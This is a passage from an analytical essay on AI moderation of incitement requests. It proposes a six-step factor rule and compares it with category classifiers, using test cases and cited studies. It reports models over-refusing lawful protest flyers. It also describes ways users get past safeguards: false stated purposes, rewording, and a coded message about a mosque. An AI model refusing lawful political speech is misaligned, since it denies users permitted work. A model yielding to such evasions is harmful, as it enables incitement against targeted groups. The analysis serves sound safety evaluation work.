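| Urge discrimination against a protected group, or seriously endorse violence against a named living person | Write the argument without the call to action |
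| Urge violence against a person, group or place | Decline |

Each of the next three steps can move the response one level towards declining: one for signs of a harmful purpose, one for a route to a large or ready audience, and one for current tension around the same target. These moves apply only if the model finds, at the sixth step, a plausible way for the text to contribute to serious harm. It would have to identify people who could get hurt and an audience that could hurt them.

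On an ordinary day, the rule would let the model write the post mocking the migrants in the hostel, although a company could still have it decline under a separate rule about demeaning content. If a crowd has gathered outside the hostel, the response moves one level toward refusal. If the user also plans to publish the post in the crowd's group chat, it moves another level, and the model would write criticism of the hostel without the insults that might rouse the crowd. If the user adds that he wants people there by nine, the model would decline.

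Asking a parliament to change the law counts as urging lawful action, so the model would write the opinion piece demanding deportations. The same provision would allow an article asking parliament to strip a religious minority of its citizenship, though many lawyers would call that article incitement to discrimination. A developer that agreed with those lawyers would need to add an exception.

### Four responses

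Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama recommend an approach that the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad proposed for social media. A company first looks for ways to prevent the harm without interfering with speech. If it must interfere, it picks the least intrusive tool and shows that the tool works. The four responses apply the same idea to a single request:

- *Comply* means writing the whole text without a warning or a lecture.
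- *Comply with context* means writing the whole text and adding useful information separately, such as the legal risk of blocking a road.
- *Write the argument without the call to action* means making the user's case, leaving out the part that urges or endorses harm, and telling the user about the omission.
- *Decline* means refusing openly, with a lawful alternative if there is one.

OpenAI's safe-completion training already uses graded responses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe three: a direct answer, a restricted answer that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The training multiplies an answer's scores for helpfulness and safety, each from 0 to 1:

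reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a user wants an article that criticises a mosque's leaders and ends by telling readers to smash its windows. The full article might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. The criticism without its violent ending might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, so training would favour it. (These scores are invented.)

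In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this training raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than a point on a four-point scale, while safety stayed about the same. The result is encouraging for graded responses in general, but more than half of the test prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, such as cybercrime, where a model can leave out details.

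### Five cases

For comparison, suppose a plain category classifier checks each request for hate and violence. For hate, it uses the prompt from *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models. The prompt covers requests that "express, encourage, or justify hatred, discrimination, or dehumanization" based on identity, and it instructs the classifier to be strict and literal and to answer "No" if unsure. For violence, it uses the MLCommons category, which rules out endorsing violent crimes as well as encouraging them.

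The table shows the results of applying both approaches by hand. An actual classifier might behave differently.

| Request | Category classifier | Illustrative rule | A change that would alter the rule's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse how Rwandan hate radio incited its listeners | Allow, though a check on the answer might block quoted broadcasts | Comply | The user wants a new broadcast in the same style about a local minority: decline |
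| Argue that tyrannicide can be justified | Block for endorsing violent crime | Comply | The essay applies the argument to a living president: write only the general argument |
| Write a flyer for a peaceful protest against the government | Allow | Comply | Such protests are illegal in the user's country: comply and explain the risk |
| Write a satirical limerick endorsing violence against a leader | Block for endorsing violent crime | Comply, with absurd violence | Someone has just shot at the leader, and the user wants to read the limerick at a rally: leave out the violence |
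| Write a post urging a crowd to attack a named mosque tonight | Block under both categories | Decline | A villain says it in a novel about an invented town: comply |

The analysis of Rwandan radio is an explanation, so the rule would allow it to quote the worst broadcasts in full. The classifier would probably allow the request too, but if a developer also runs it on the answer, it might flag the page of dehumanising insults quoted there.

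The tyrannicide essay does endorse a kind of killing, so the classifier would be correct to place it in a category defined by the word "endorse". The illustrative rule gives more weight to the fact that the essay has no living target and doesn't call on anyone to act.

The two approaches agree about the flyer. But the Oversight Board's study found that models refused requests for flyers like this one even with the cloud providers' safety filters off. A developer could replace a category classifier with a better rule and still have a model that won't criticise the Thai king, because the refusal comes from its training. The developer would also have to train the model on the new rule.

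The limerick is the hardest case. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, warns that harmful content often "masquerades as humour, irony, or satire", so the label "satirical" isn't enough to justify writing the limerick. Unlike a human moderator, who has to decide whether a finished joke is a threat, a model can choose what happens in the joke. It can have a giant pudding squash the president, which gives nobody a plan to copy. If the user rejects that and asks for a rifle and the president's actual route to work, the request is no longer satire in any useful sense.

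The classifier and the rule both stop the call to attack the mosque. A coded version is harder to catch: "The mosque on Mill Road is open until nine. You all know what to bring." A literal classifier that answers "No" when unsure would probably allow this. The rule would catch it only if the user had said something revealing earlier or the developer had supplied a warning about the mosque.

In these five cases, the rule permits more political argument than the categories do, but it catches incitement better only when the model has information that it may not have. The cases were designed to bring out the contrast, so they don't show how often the two approaches would disagree in ordinary use.

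### Objections

Users can lie about their purpose. Slides from Better Internet for Kids describe a 2025 test of ChatGPT on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, in which researchers easily got around its safety filters by claiming that a request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". Small changes in wording can also get past a refusal. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model two versions of the same question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model answered the technical-sounding version in detail and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

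The illustrative rule limits the value of lying about purpose, because claiming a harmless one never makes the model more likely to comply. Only evidence of a harmful purpose affects the response. The model can still help a teacher who needs a sample call to violence for a class on propaganda, even though the stated purpose doesn't count in the teacher's favour. It could set the speech in an invented town and add notes on each technique, which would take very little away from the lesson. An agitator could still use the speech by putting a real place name back in, so these changes make misuse less convenient but don't prevent it.

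Weighing factors is also less predictable than applying a list, and a long rule with six steps gives a model more text to misread. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested how much hate speech classifiers depend on the definition they receive. In the decision models tested, which choose from a fixed set of answers, adding a dataset's own definition changed 2.8 to 28 percent of predictions. Across all 28 comparisons, the definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in eight and reduced it in eight.

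Fixed starting responses and one-level moves remove some of this uncertainty. There are four starting responses, and steps 3 to 6 each have a "yes" or "no" result, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. A developer could publish the response to each one, with examples. Users would then know how a finding of "current tension" affects the response, but they still couldn't predict whether the model would make that finding. A list also leaves some uncertainty, since people can disagree about whether an essay "endorses" violence.

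Separate steps also make mistakes easier to investigate. If a model declines to write a flyer because it has found tension around the government, the developer can see which step caused the refusal. Paschalides and colleagues caution that a record of the steps shows which answer determined the result but not whether it was correct.

A third objection is that models lack knowledge of local tensions. Some of this knowledge changes slowly, such as which insults a community finds threatening and why. The system in *Mod-Guide* (2026) retrieves relevant passages from a collection of texts gathered from Indigenous ethnic and religious minority communities and gives them to a language model that comments on insensitive speech. A developer could use similar collections to help a model recognise coded terms in step 2.

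No such collection would show that a crowd gathered outside a temple an hour ago, and many towns would have neither a recent news report nor a warning from the developer. A default that treats every day as ordinary would then be wrong when a mistake is most dangerous. Assuming tension everywhere instead would make the model cautious about every minority in every town, even when members of those minorities are writing about themselves.

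A government that wants to stop a demonstration could also abuse warnings by telling a developer that the capital is tense. The developer should therefore issue warnings only about people or places at risk of attack, and not treat official anger about a protest as evidence of danger.

The last objection is that a rule that refuses only when every factor is met would allow too much harmful speech. The UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center calls the full Rabat test "a high threshold", which suits a criminal trial but not a refusal. Paschalides and colleagues saw this problem when they split definitions of hate speech into separate questions. A small model called Laya identified 55 percent of the hateful texts in one dataset when it judged them in a single step, but only 28 percent when it answered separate questions about intent, target and conduct. With separate questions, it missed hateful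 texts most often because it judged the abuse unintentional.

The illustrative rule avoids this because the first two steps are enough for a refusal. A model doesn't need evidence of intent to refuse to write a call to burn down a mosque. The later steps can only make the response more cautious, so the greater danger is probably overblocking. An overcautious model could find a little tension and a doubtful purpose in many requests and refuse ordinary political speech. The sixth step is supposed to prevent that, but it relies on judging likelihood, which models do poorly.

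A more basic doubt is whether separate questions help at all. The Rulemapping experiment found large gains in precision, but Paschalides and colleagues, testing ten models on three datasets, found that separate questions significantly improved the score in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model tested, fell from 0.78 to 0.72 on one dataset and barely changed on the others. With separate questions, the two OpenAI models tended to flag more hateful texts but also more acceptable ones.

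Part of the difference may come from the labels, since most datasets in the newer study are labelled with an overall judgement instead of one built from answers to small questions. The newer results also concern hate speech in general, not incitement. A developer shouldn't assume that a factor rule will be more accurate just because lawyers would find it more sensible. The model identified in step 2 may correctly identify whom a text targets but misclassify what the text does. All six decision models scored above 0.92 at identifying the group mentioned, but none scored above 0.54 at classifying the type of abuse.

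### Combining the rule with a classifier

Running six steps on every request would be wasteful, since most people want help with emails or code. A developer could use a classifier that uses little compute to flag anything that might involve hate or violence, and apply the factor rule only to what it flags. Von Cossel proposes a similar division of work, and OpenAI already uses one in some areas.

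Under this design, the classifier would wrongly flag the tyrannicide essay and the limerick, and the rule would then release them. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues improved the overall score on all three datasets by sending GPT-6 Sol the texts that Laya classified with the least confidence.

The savings could be large. In the same study, classifying 1,000 short texts cost about 3.3 cents with Jev, a commercial decision model, and $1.18 with GPT-6 Sol. If Jev checked everything and sent 2 percent of the texts to Sol, the cost would be

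3.3 + (0.02 × 118) ≈ 5.7 cents per 1,000 texts.

A factor rule would take more processing than this because it needs the whole conversation and perhaps a news search, but it would apply only to flagged requests.

The combined system applies the rule only to texts that the classifier flags, so it would probably miss the coded message about Mill Road. A developer could reduce this risk by applying the rule to some requests whatever their score, for example when the user wants hundreds of versions, when an agent is about to publish a post about a group, or when the text names a place covered by a current warning.

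OpenAI sometimes runs its slower check in the background so that users don't have to wait. That is reasonable for an essay, because little harm can happen in the few seconds before the check finishes. But if an agent can publish directly, the developer should hold the post until the check is done.

The second stage will also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores of 82.9 percent on one public moderation dataset and 79.3 percent on another for the larger version of that policy-reading model. The smaller version did just as well on the first and slightly better on the second, so using a bigger model wouldn't necessarily help. OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. A developer introducing a factor rule could do the same, provided it measures wrongful refusals rather than waiting for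 complaints.

### A decisive test

The best way to test a factor rule is with pairs of requests that differ in only one factor. For example, a user might ask for a post condemning a mosque's leadership when the town is quiet, and again when an armed group is standing outside the mosque. If the system gives the same response to both, it isn't using context. A system that refuses both would still get credit on a conventional test for stopping the dangerous one.

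Researchers already build hate speech datasets this way. For one dataset used by Paschalides and colleagues, annotators made the smallest possible change to a text, such as adding a negation, so that its correct label reversed. A test of refusals would need to change the surrounding facts as well as the words:

- The text explains a call to violence, or makes one.
- The target is an invented town, or a real address.
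- The user gives no purpose, or says that he wants people to get hurt.
- The user wants one draft, or has an agent ready to publish 500.
- The town is quiet, or a crowd has gathered.
- The building is derelict, or full of people.

Some pairs should differ in ways that ought not to matter, such as the user's race or the nationality of the politician a flyer criticises. Without these pairs, a system that reacted to every change would look sensitive to context.

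Legal experts in several countries should supply the labels. Five countries with different legal traditions, such as the United States, Germany, Kenya, India and Brazil, would be a reasonable start. The experts would first choose one of the four responses for each request, then judge the systems' finished answers under their own country's law, without knowing which system wrote them. They should also label each factor separately, as Paschalides and colleagues call for, which would help distinguish a model's errors from disagreements about the policy.

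Experts will disagree about some requests, and the researchers should keep those requests in the results and publish the disagreements. Averaging the results across countries would hide cases where a system follows American law well but German law badly.

The test should report two error rates for every system. The overblocking rate is the share of requests with a lawful answer that the system refused or answered more weakly than it needed to. The underblocking rate is the share of requests for incitement that it fulfilled.

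With 400 pairs for each of the six factors, the test would have 4,800 requests. An error rate of 10 percent measured on 400 requests has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large difference between systems. If three experts in each of five countries spent two minutes on each request, the initial labeling would take 2,400 hours, or 160 hours per expert. Judging the systems' answers would take longer, so the experts might have to check only a sample.

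The test should compare four systems: a category classifier, the factor rule, the two combined, and a model told only to refuse incitement. The last is important because a capable model may do as well with that one-sentence instruction as with the factor rule's six steps. Each system should also be tested with several wordings of its instructions, since Palla and colleagues showed that even punctuation can change a model's decisions.

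The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. Suppose every system lets through about 5 percent of requests for incitement. If the category classifier refuses 20 percent of lawful requests and the factor rule refuses 8 percent, the rule is probably worth the extra effort. If both refuse about 10 percent, a developer would do better to keep the list and improve its definitions.
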